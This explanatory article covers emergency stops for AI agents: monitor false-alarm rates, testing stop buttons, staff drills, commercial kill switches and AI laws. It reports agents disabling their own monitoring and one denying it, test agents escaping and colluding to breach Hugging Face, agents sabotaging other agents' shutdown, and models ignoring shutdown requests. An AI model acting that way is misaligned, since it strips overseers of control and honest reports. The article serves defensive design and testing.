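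An agent may also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during tasks and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent should therefore have no access to the monitor's settings. The effect gate can also refuse further writes when the monitor's regular reports stop arriving.

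### How many automatic stops are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false stops if real emergencies are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is a runaway, and the monitor stops 99% of runaways but also 1% of normal runs. Out of 100,000 runs, it would stop 99 of the 100 runaways and 999 of the 99,900 normal runs, so about 91% of its stops would be false.

In general, if p is the share of runs that are runaways, d the detection rate and f the rate of false trips, the share of stops that are real is

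(p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| Per 100,000 runs | Real stops | False stops | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 999 | 91% |
| False trips fall to 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Only 1 run in 10,000 is a runaway | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

Better detection hardly changes the result because the false stops come from normal runs, so the designer has to lower the rate of false trips. The effect of that rate also depends on whether it applies to a whole run or a single check. A monitor that checks a run 50 times, with a 1% chance of a false trip each time, would stop about 40% of normal runs if the checks were independent.

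The stops can still be worthwhile. If a restart takes 10 minutes and repairing a real fault takes 480, as before, the 999 false stops take about 167 hours and the 99 real ones save about 790. If each restart takes two hours, the false stops take about 2,000 hours and the company would be better off without the monitor.

False stops also affect how staff respond. After ten in a row, an employee will be tempted to restart the agent without looking, even though the next stop may be real. The security company Check Point warns that users may start to bypass controls that interrupt their work too readily, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN.

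Check Point favours an automatic stop when an attacker has hijacked an agent, since people are too slow to respond. For the more common case of an agent that pursues its task too zealously, it proposes blocking the dangerous action and suggesting a safe alternative. In its own laboratory tests, this combination prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. Check Point is promoting this approach, and the tests did not involve a commercial product.

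A second monitor can also filter out false alarms. If it confirms 99% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 98 real stops and 100 false ones remain. This is why OpenAI can let its first layer raise many false alarms. But the second check takes time, and the agent may continue to do damage unless it has to wait for the result.

### Pausing before a full stop

Supporters of automatic triggers can reply that the software can pause the agent instead of fully stopping it, and a person can let it continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that did this during internal use of a model for long tasks. The monitor checks everything the agent has done in the session instead of one action at a time, and it can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI says the user can then continue the work after a false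 alarm.

If a review takes one minute, the 999 false alarms take up about 17 hours instead of 167. This is a good reason to try a pause first, if somebody is available to review it. If the agent pauses at two in the morning and nobody looks until eight, the company loses six hours of work, but the pause still must not end by itself.

A reviewer who knows that 10 in 11 alarms are false has good reason to expect another false one, and may dismiss a real one. If reviewers dismiss half of the real alarms, the company stops only about 50% of runaways, even though the monitor detects 99%. Reviewers can check an alert that shows the old and new addresses side by side, but they have to guess if it reads only "unusual activity". The cap should stay in force after the reviewer lets the agent continue, so that a wrong decision affects at most 100 records.

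### The Hugging Face incident

An automatic trigger can also help when an incident lasts for days, because people may fail to notice it or decide not to act. One example is the intrusion into Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check the report's main findings.

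| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a test of the agents' hacking skills and advise that the test can continue. |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised system offline. It resumes the tests on July 7. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face. The intrusion continues until July 13. |
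| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the company's own systems. |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It finds and shuts down another version from the same family on July 29. |

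The agents had been on the internet for about eleven and a half days before the alert on July 19. OpenAI then took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, during which the agents gained further access to its systems. Stopping the tests did not complete the containment, because related versions of the model were still running days later.

The most useful opportunity to stop the test came on June 27, when the monitoring tool raised an alert and people reviewed it but decided that no stop was necessary. A faster stop button would not have helped, but a rule that paused the test until someone had ruled out a real problem might have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

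OpenAI later ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor after learning what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of incident.

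### OpenAI's shutdown procedures

After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor flagged a problem. OpenAI also said it was working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff did not respond.

On September 2, OpenAI told US Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI plans a range of responses based on severity and eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

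In November, OpenAI introduced a system that could carry out such shutdowns. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that keeps track of the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each job gets an identifying number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the program that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
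3. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room its number. No person has to pass on the command.
4. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the program running the model refuses its further requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores earlier answers so that Control Room doesn't have to handle every request from scratch. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the models reject all requests from research jobs, much as the records agent's tools don't act when they can't reach the effect gate.

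Control Room cuts off the model's output but doesn't stop its side effects. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's own program may keep running after the stop, though it can't get anything more from the model. If the records agent had only this kind of stop, it could make up to 70 more ordinary corrections before its model stopped responding, and a bulk change already under way could still finish.

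The 35 seconds also start only after a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, so they don't include the time taken to detect the problem. According to CIOL, OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false.

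## Testing that the stop works

To test the emergency stop, someone triggers it while an agent is making harmless changes and measures how long the changes continue. The company in the example has so far only calculated that the last change lands within 5 seconds of the press. That calculation would miss anything its author overlooked, such as a tool that bypasses the effect gate.

The records agent now has a gate that refreshes the stop flag every second, bulk changes split into batches of 25 records, a 3.5-second lease, and a cap of 100 records for any unapproved job. The company has to test these parts together, with the same buttons its employees use.

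### Preparing the test

The company should write down what counts as a pass before the first press. Otherwise, testers who see a change land after 5.4 seconds may decide that the network was unusually slow that day and leave the run out. Khan fixed the condition for a violation before each framework test, so every run had a yes-or-no result. For the records agent, a stop passes if:

- the last change lands in the database within 5 seconds of the press;
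- no further change lands until someone releases the stop, even after a restart;
- the page shows "Stop confirmed" only after the last change;
- the log holds the old and new values of every changed record.

The company also has to define what makes a run invalid before testing begins. If a tester means to press stop during a bulk change but presses after it has ended, it is fair to repeat the press. An agent's delay in stopping after the press is never a reason to call a run invalid.

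The test agent needs a harmless stand-in for everything it can change, such as a copy of the database with invented customers and a mail server that accepts messages but delivers none. The network should also block the agent from the live systems, in case someone forgot a stand-in. Each stand-in has to be as slow as the real system. If a write takes 0.01 seconds on the copy and 0.5 seconds on the live database, stops will look up to half a second faster than they are.

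Tests should also use the same software versions, settings and number of workers as the live system. Joshi found that tests of separate parts of the harness passed while the installed application was wrong, in one case because a simulated clock hid a real wait. The automatic tests also ran the harness in only one of its two modes, so no one noticed that 32 recorded results and six test files were failing in the other.

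The database should keep the log used to judge whether a stop passes the test, and the agent must not be able to change or delete entries with its login. The harness's own log is unsuitable for the same reason that "Stop confirmed" depends on a response from the database. Each entry needs a consecutive number as well as a time, so that events from the same millisecond can be put in order. Joshi warns that a test becomes unreliable if it counts such events as coming after the stop.

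A failed test can also look like a pass if two clocks disagree. Suppose the employee's laptop is 2 seconds ahead of the database. If the last change lands 5.5 seconds after the press, the two logs show a difference of only 3.5 seconds. To avoid this, the company can have one program click the button and watch the database, using a single clock. Any delay in seeing a change then makes the stop look slower than it was, which is safer than making it look faster.

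### One press, step by step

1. Start the agent on the copy and check that changes are landing.
2. Bring the agent to the chosen moment, such as the middle of a bulk change.
3. Press the stop button and record the time.
4. Read the number and time of the last change from the database's log.
5. Try to write a record with the agent's old login. The database should refuse.
6. Restart the harness without releasing the stop, and check that nothing starts.
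7. Keep watching until the longest timer, retry or queue could have run out.
8. Compare the messages on the page with the log.
9. Release the stop, restore the copy and begin again.

Step 5 is necessary because an agent that has run out of work makes no changes, just like one that has been stopped. Step 7 can take a long time. If the agent can schedule an hourly job, a tester who watches for only a minute will probably miss it. The company could watch for a minute after most presses and overnight after a few.

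### Checking that the test can fail

A faulty test may pass every stop, so the company should first try it on a stop that it has deliberately broken. Joshi planted three mistakes, one at a time, in a copy of the harness, and ran about 40 recorded situations on each version. The tests reported a difference in 35, 8 and 16 situations, respectively. To break the records agent's stop, a programmer could give one worker a direct login to the database, make the gate lose its record of the stop when it restarts, or have the page show "Stop confirmed" immediately. If the test passes any of these versions, the company has to repair the test before using it.

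Khan used a similar check when measuring how often models combine a risky action with a harmless look-up. Three models almost never did. Khan then tested the models with only two harmless look-ups. GPT-4o combined them in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three never did in 90 trials, so their low rates were not evidence of caution. When Khan reached one of these three, Llama 3.3 70B, through another provider, it combined the risky action with a look-up in about 8% of the runs where it used the risky tool, and in 90% on one task.

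Test equipment can end an operation that the stop did not. Joshi placed a relay between the harness and the model's provider to create faults on demand, but the relay itself timed out after about six minutes of silence, so Joshi had to bypass it to find out how long the harness would wait.

### When to press

Each moment in an agent's work gives the stop a different way to fail.

| Moment | How to bring it about | Failure it exposes |
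|---|---|---|
| The model is generating a reply | A stand-in for the model holds back half of the reply. | The harness accepts the rest and starts the tool call in it. |
| A long tool call is running | The tester starts a bulk change. | The change continues after the page says it has stopped. |
| A program is waiting to retry | The database copy returns a temporary error. | The program sends the request again after the stop. |
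| An approval is pending | The tester leaves a request open, presses stop, then clicks "Allow". | The late approval releases the action, or a parallel action gets through. |
| Sub-agents are starting | The tester presses when two of the four workers are running. | The other two start after the stop. |
| The network is down | The tester cuts one connection just before or after the press. | The gate relies on an old flag, or the page shows a false confirmation. |
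| The harness has restarted | The tester kills and relaunches it after the stop. | The agent forgets the stop and resumes its work. |

Joshi found that killing the harness before it had set up its response to stop signals left a command running. A company should therefore run a separate test of pressing stop during start-up, in addition to testing what happens when the agent restarts after a stop.

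Sub-agents can be hard to stop because some systems have no single command that stops all of them. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage from groups of agents, compares the stop controls of several systems. With A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one, so a task that begins after the operator has made the list could keep running. In Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft framework, agents that have already received a message continue after someone cancels the group's work.

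Some faults depend so much on timing that testers could wait months for them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that researchers therefore create them deliberately, for instance with NetEm, which loses, delays, duplicates or corrupts messages on a real network. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay the handover between two particular agents. The tool records the disturbed run in the same form as a normal one, so testers can compare the two. The company can use such tools to separately disturb the connections from the page to the stop server, from the stop server to the gate, and from the gate to the database.

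A stop that works at one point in a run may fail at another. Joshi's harness stopped immediately when Joshi interrupted it during a model's reply, but pressing Ctrl-C while a command was running had failed to end the command. The result also depends on how the harness is stopped. When Joshi killed it abruptly instead, the command ended too in all three attempts.

The timing of a stop request also matters when the stop depends on the model's cooperation. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks and work sessions. They tested seven models with six different requests, 63,000 tests in all, and let the models check whether a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 21.6% of the earliest requests but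 only 2.9% of the latest. On another, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1% towards the end, so testing at only one point could have given a misleading result for either model.

Within each phase, the test program should vary the moment of the press. The gate refreshes its flag every second, so a program that always presses 0.1 seconds before a refresh will measure about 0.6 seconds every time, even though a press just after a refresh can take 1.5 seconds.

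### How many presses

Pressing the stop at random moments mostly tests whatever the agent does most. Bulk changes take up 2% of the running time, so the probability that 100 random presses all miss them is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.13. The company would need about 15,000 random presses, on average, to test 300 stops during bulk changes. Starting a bulk change and pressing the stop while it runs is much quicker. A few random presses are still worthwhile, because they may hit a moment that nobody thought to put on the list.

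The number of presses depends on how rare a failure the company wants to rule out. If the stop fails in a share p of presses, and the presses are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If the stop failed on at least 1% of presses, the probability of 300 presses all succeeding would be at most 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.049. A company that sees no failures in 300 presses can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

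| Failure rate to rule out | Presses needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the number of presses gives nearly the same limits. Joshi's thirty repetitions are enough to find a fault that affects one stop in ten, but about three times out of four they would miss a fault that affects one stop in a hundred.

These limits assume that every press succeeds. One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. After a failure, the company should find and fix the cause, then start counting again from zero, because the earlier presses tested a different program.

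Each of the seven moments tested has its own limit, and each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach about 30%. To be 95% confident in all seven limits together, the company needs 492 successful presses at each moment.

#### What counts as independent

Three hundred presses on one quiet afternoon share the same network and database load, so they provide less information than 300 presses spread over several weeks. Biyani and colleagues had this problem because they tested each task many times, so they treated all the responses from one task as a group when calculating their margins of error.

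Their results also show that a perfect score may be poor evidence of how a model behaves under other conditions. In a separate round without a way to check the requests, Grok 4.6 had no failures in 300 shutdown requests. If the 300 responses were independent, the model's failure rate on such tasks would be below 1%. But they came from only 50 tasks with six requests each, and treating only the tasks as independent raises the upper limit to about 6%. On a different set of tasks, the same model failed to comply with 7.3% of the requests. Similarly, 300 successful stops with four workers are not reliable evidence that the stop will work with forty.

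### What testing cannot establish

No number of successful presses can establish the longest possible delay, because the slowest stop may happen only when certain events coincide, and they may not have done so in the test. Suppose one press in 100 coincides with a locked record, and one in 100 with a lost message. If these are unrelated, they occur together about once in 10,000 presses, and a series of 300 has about a 3% chance of including that case. Testers can deliberately create only the combinations they have thought of.

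Analysing the code, as the company did to calculate its worst case, helps because it starts with everything the program can do. It can also expose gaps in the tests. Joshi counted 62 places where the harness's main loop could end or change course. The 65 ordinary test scenarios reached only 16 of them, and additional scenarios with deliberate faults reached the rest.

The tests can also expose a mistake in the analysis. On a working connection, the records agent's last change should take effect within 1.5 seconds of the stop server receiving the command. If a tester measures 2.4 seconds, the agent has still met its 5-second limit, but the calculation left something out. The company should find out what before relying on the calculated worst case for conditions it can't test.

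Formal verification uses mathematics to check all the states of a system, including those that testers would never try. *AgentRFC* (2026) applies it to the protocols through which agents communicate. A program called a model checker explores every state that a simplified, finite description of the system can reach. When it finds a state that breaks a rule, it gives the shortest series of steps that leads to it, and a test program repeats those steps on the real software. For the records agent, this might reveal that an old approval gets through if it arrives while the gate restarts and a worker is being replaced.

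A simplified description may differ from the installed program, so Khan compared the two over millions of random operations. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) avoids this problem for one small part of a gate by checking the actual function that the live program calls, for every possible input. It also confirms, in a separate model, that the dangerous configuration it rules out could occur. Without that check, the proof might hold only because the configuration was impossible anyway.

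These proofs cover which requests a gate refuses, but usually not how soon it starts refusing them. A gate that refuses every request after receiving the stop flag may still receive the flag a minute late. The company therefore needs to prove or test the gate's decisions, enforce time limits on the delays, and test whether the installed system makes the right decisions and stays within the limits.

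### Testing the people

The employee has 45 of the 50 seconds, so the company also has to test whether people notice the problem and press the button. Testers can run a drill by connecting the agent's page to the copy and letting the agent there start swapping addresses. They should pause the real agent first, so that it can't malfunction unwatched during the drill. Employees should know that drills take place and that a mistake won't count against them, but not when the next drill will be, because a drill they expect measures only how quickly they find the button.

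The testers note when the first record goes wrong, when the page first shows a sign of it, and when the employee presses stop. These times separate the page's delay in showing the problem from the employee's delay in responding to it. If the page takes 8 seconds to show a change, the employee has 37 seconds left.

The testers have to define the first visible sign before the drill, because people disagree about when an agent has gone wrong. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) reports that three people hardly agreed when they used the same written criteria to mark when someone should have interrupted an agent. If testers chose the moment afterwards, they could make a slow reaction look fast. For the records agent, the sign could be the first time the page shows a pair of swapped addresses side by side.

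The results must include the people who never press the stop control. Suppose 20 employees each take the test once. Thirteen press within the time limit, four press later and three do not press in ten minutes. An average reaction time would leave out those three, who did worst, so it is more useful to report that 65% pressed in time and 15% never pressed.

Small groups leave a lot of uncertainty. With 7 failures among 20 employees, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 15% to 59%. Even if all 20 had pressed in time, the company could only have ruled out a failure rate above about 14%. Testing the same five people four times is no substitute for testing 20, since anyone who has just been through a drill is likely to watch more closely. The company should also observe some periods without a fault to find out how often people stop the agent unnecessarily.

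The group should include experienced staff, who may wait longer than beginners. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced operators gave a robot more time to find its own way and stepped in when they saw that it was inefficient or failing. Waiting makes sense when a robot is merely stuck, but the records agent spoils 20 more records every 10 seconds an employee waits.

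### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, an article in Homeland Security Newswire proposed a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that both their access and their activity have ended. It recommends giving agents no access until the organisation is sure they will stop, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

It also demands that organisations test agents working together. Its main example is the July intrusion into Hugging Face. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards. Still, testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed what they would do together.

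Agents may also interfere with each other's shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 study in which Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff tested 17 models. An agent interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These were controlled experiments, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they are a good reason to include other agents in a drill.

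For the records agent, the team consists of the four workers and any other agent that can exchange messages with them. Suppose the company has a second agent that sends invoices. Before pressing stop, a tester could have the records agent ask it to finish the address corrections. If the second agent then makes the corrections with its own login, the damage continues even though all four workers have stopped. When many agents take part, the company should report the slowest stop as well as the typical one, as *Airlock* does with reaction times in a stress test of 63 agents.

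Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a similar drill for internet providers in more practical detail. An employee gives a test agent several simulated changes, including a notification that is waiting to go out and an account update in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether:

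- the queued actions stopped;
- the credentials no longer work;
- the delegated tasks ended;
- the log recorded what happened.

Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as evidence that the stop works. He suggests hiding a false instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise, to see whether the agent treats it as an order.

Both proposals are opinion articles without test results, and neither sets a time limit for the stop or specifies how often to repeat the drill. If a stop fails one time in ten, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Stopping a hundred agents at once still counts as only one test of any gate they share. A drill is most useful for finding forgotten connections between systems. The company needs the longer series of presses to measure the stop's reliability and speed.

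### Results for the records agent, and when to repeat the tests

The company's results might look like this. It tested the retry first and repaired a fault before starting the other series.

| Moment of the press | Presses | Longest time to the last change | Late stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to retry, before the repair | 212 | 31 seconds | 1 |
| Waiting to retry, after the repair | 300 | 1.5 seconds | 0 |
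| Model generating a reply | 300 | 1.6 seconds | 0 |
| Bulk change running | 300 | 1.7 seconds | 0 |
| Approval pending | 300 | 1.6 seconds | 0 |
| Workers starting | 300 | 1.6 seconds | 0 |
| Gate's connection cut | 300 | 4.1 seconds | 0 |
| Harness restarted after the stop | 300 | 1.6 seconds | 0 |

The late stop came from an old tool that had its own database login and retried a failed write without going through the gate. The company removed the login. In another 30 runs, nobody pressed the button during an unapproved bulk change. The gate blocked every change after the hundredth record.

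The software passed, with a failure rate below about 1% at each moment under the tested conditions. But seven of the 20 employees did not press stop in time, so the company can't rely on employees to keep the damage below 100 records. It should therefore choose the stricter cap, which stays in force after an approval, then make the swapped addresses easier to see and repeat the drill with other employees.

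A stop that passed its test last year may no longer work, like the old function that Knight Capital never retested. A stop can also slow down without any change to its own code, for example because the database has grown. The company could use the following schedule, with shorter intervals if its software changes often.

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| New version of the model, harness or database | 30 automatic presses at each moment |
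| New tool, worker or connected service | The full series for every moment that it affects |
| Change to the gate, the stop server or the agent's logins | The full series for all moments |
| Every week | One press of each live button at a quiet time |
| Every six months, or after a change to the page | Unannounced drills with employees |

The weekly press is necessary because tests on a copy can't show whether the wall button in the office is still connected to the live agent. The company should also compare the longest stopping times with earlier results. If the longest time for bulk changes rises from 1.7 seconds to 3 over several months, the company can look for the cause while every stop is still passing.

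## Judging a product or a rule that promises a stop

The company in the example knows how quickly its agent stops because it has pressed the button more than 2,000 times. Someone who buys an agent, or a control for one, may have only the stopping time in the supplier's manual, and most AI laws that require a stop don't specify a time. Five questions help to judge such products and laws.

| Question | What a vague claim can hide | Answer for the records agent |
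|---|---|---|
| From which event to which event does the time run? | The clock starts after the command has reached a server, or ends at a message instead of the last change. | From the press of the button to the last change in the database |
| Is it a worst case? | The figure is an average, a target or a result from a quiet day. | Yes, 5 seconds under stated conditions |
| Which effects does the stop cover? | Running commands, sub-agents or work at other companies continue. | Everything that the agent and its four workers have started |
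| What happens if the link fails? | An agent that never receives the command carries on. | The gate's lease runs out, and the last write ends within 4 seconds. |
| Who tested it, and how? | The supplier tested one idle agent. | The company, with 300 presses at each of seven moments. No outsider has repeated the tests. |

### A stop in under 500 milliseconds

OW-KAI Technologies' *Agent Kill-Switch* (2026), the manual for a control called ASCEND, promises an emergency shutdown in under 500 milliseconds, from the click to the agent's stop. During ordinary corrections, the records agent would change only one record in that time. Such a fast shutdown would solve most of the company's timing problem if the 500 milliseconds were measured to the agent's last change to a record.

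The manual's sample record instead measures the time from when the supplier's server issues the command to when the agent acknowledges it, 450 milliseconds later. In the sample program for the agent, the acknowledgement doesn't depend on anything having stopped. The program marks itself as blocked, calls a routine for stopping all operations and then sends the acknowledgement. But the routine is empty, and customers must write their own, according to a comment in the code. A customer who forgot would still see an acknowledgement within half a second, even though a bulk change already under way would run to its end.

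The 500 milliseconds is also a target, which OW-KAI Technologies divides among four stages. The manual lists an actual total of about 300 milliseconds but doesn't include how many stops that figure is based on, how busy the system was or how long the slowest stop took.

The sample program checks whether it is blocked before it starts an action. This prevents new actions if every tool includes the check, but it doesn't end a running command. A customer with several agents may have a bigger problem, because in the sample program they all read their commands from one queue, and an agent deletes each message it picks up, even if the command was for another agent. The queue is an Amazon service that normally hands each message to one reader at a time, so the invoice agent could pick up and discard a stop command for the records agent. If each of the four workers ran this program, a command to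 stop all agents might reach only one of them. The finished product may work differently from the sample, but a buyer should insist on a test with several agents.

If the queue fails, an agent can request waiting commands directly from the supplier's server. Nothing in the sample stops an agent that can reach neither the queue nor the server. A restart could also undo the stop, because the program starts unblocked, the message is no longer in the queue, and the server's list of waiting commands omits those already acknowledged by an agent. According to the manual, a blocked agent can't resume until an administrator allows it, so the server may refuse the agent's actions in some other way. The buyer can find out by restarting a blocked agent.

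The manual names no outside tester. It recommends a monthly drill, which passes if the recorded time is under 500 milliseconds. Since that time ends when the stop is acknowledged, a stop whose routine does nothing would still pass.

The product also seems to be meant for security staff rather than whoever sees the damage first. Only administrators can send the command, they must give a reason, and under the suggested procedure they first confirm the incident. An employee who has 45 seconds to notice swapped addresses and press a button could not use it in time.

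### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

In November 2026, the US security company CrowdStrike announced AI Kill Switch. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that security staff can use the product to terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to their company's network. The combination is sensible because even a relaunched agent can do little without network access.

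Cybernews gives no stopping time and mentions no independent test, so a buyer would have to ask CrowdStrike for both. The buyer should also ask what happens to work that an outside service has already accepted, whether the product can stop an agent on a computer without CrowdStrike's software, and whether a laptop that is offline when someone presses the switch will still block the agent.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objects that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." Staff must first notice the harm, work out which agent is causing it and act in time, then prove afterwards what the agent did. The objection applies to any stop that relies on a person to trigger it. In the records company's drill, seven of 20 employees did not press the stop in time.

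CrowdStrike can reply that it sells the switch as part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors a company's agents. The switch's value then depends on how quickly the monitoring detects a fault and how many false alarms it raises. Parnes's comparison of the switch to a brake fits better than that of CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, who has compared it to a car's airbag. An airbag inflates by itself in a crash, while this switch, as described, needs someone to use it.

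### What AI laws require

Few laws on AI require a stop at all. Perez examined 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in seven:

- the EU's AI Act;
- California's AI Transparency Act;
- two Chinese measures, on generative AI and on human-like AI services;
- two Korean framework acts, one on "intelligent informatization" and one on AI;
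- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Only the EU act, Korea's older act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four suspend a service or withdraw the right to use one. None of the seven sets out how several companies should coordinate a stop or when the system may run again.

The proportion depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the 40 are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, none with a stop requirement. Counting those 13 as one law would make it seven out of 28. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and thinks the list is probably incomplete.

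#### The EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include certain uses of AI in areas such as employment and education. The supplier must enable the people overseeing such a system to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state."

The article contains no time limit, so a supplier could apparently comply with a button that takes a minute to work. The Act doesn't define a safe state either. It gives the button to the overseers, and no public authority may press it. Article 26(5) requires a company to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk. But the company may control only its own part of the system, because the model often runs on another company's servers.

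On testing, the supplier must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation before selling the system. This is more than many products offer, but the assessment happens before anyone has used the system for real work.

The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the records agent would probably not count as high-risk, since it only corrects addresses.

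#### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to ask a developer or provider to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

The article has a clear trigger that doesn't depend on the company's own judgment, which is rare among these laws. But it sets no time limit and doesn't oblige anyone to build the shutdown function beforehand, which the science minister may only recommend. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every agency and no dedicated body is responsible for using it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown,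 which suggests that the government did not consider the matter settled.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible authority can also order a suspension. Because these measures come after the incident, they can prevent further harm but don't replace an emergency stop button.

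### The US bills

No US federal law requires an AI system to have a stop. As of early December 2026, Congress was still considering several proposals.

| Proposal | Who would stop the system | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The developer, which Homeland Security could order to act | In committee on November 26 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The developer | A senator blocked an attempt to fast-track it on September 16. |
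| Frontier Act (House) | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development. | Introduced in July |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had intruded into Hugging Face. The bill's official title describes its aim as "a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology" (U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026)). Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to be able to stop a model from processing requests, restrict users, reduce its computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut it down. The bill would not create a central switch in a government building. The government could order these measures after certain incidents, such as unintended AI behaviour that caused ten deaths or $100 million in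 damage, or a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down.

The bill sets no fixed time for stopping, and a developer that received an order would have to act "as soon as practicable". Before issuing the order, Homeland Security would have to establish that a covered incident had happened and consult other officials. Companies would have up to 15 days to report such an incident. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue detailed rules, which might include a time limit.

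The measures act on the model and its users, so tool calls that a harness had already received would still go ahead. Perez also points out that the order would go only to the developer. It wouldn't bind the cloud companies or the programs that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The bill does better on testing because the developer would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials could check through audits and inspections.

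Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would apply only to a few large systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports thresholds of more than $100 million in computing costs for training and at least $500 million in operator revenue from the system in the previous year. An incident would count only if it happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered it.

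A developer could challenge an order within 48 hours but would have to obey it in the meantime. Perez criticises the bill for allowing orders with no end date and for setting no conditions for restarting the system.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in early January. He will have more influence afterwards, as House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November. Democrats will also control Congress from January, but President Trump has opposed measures that could hold back the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

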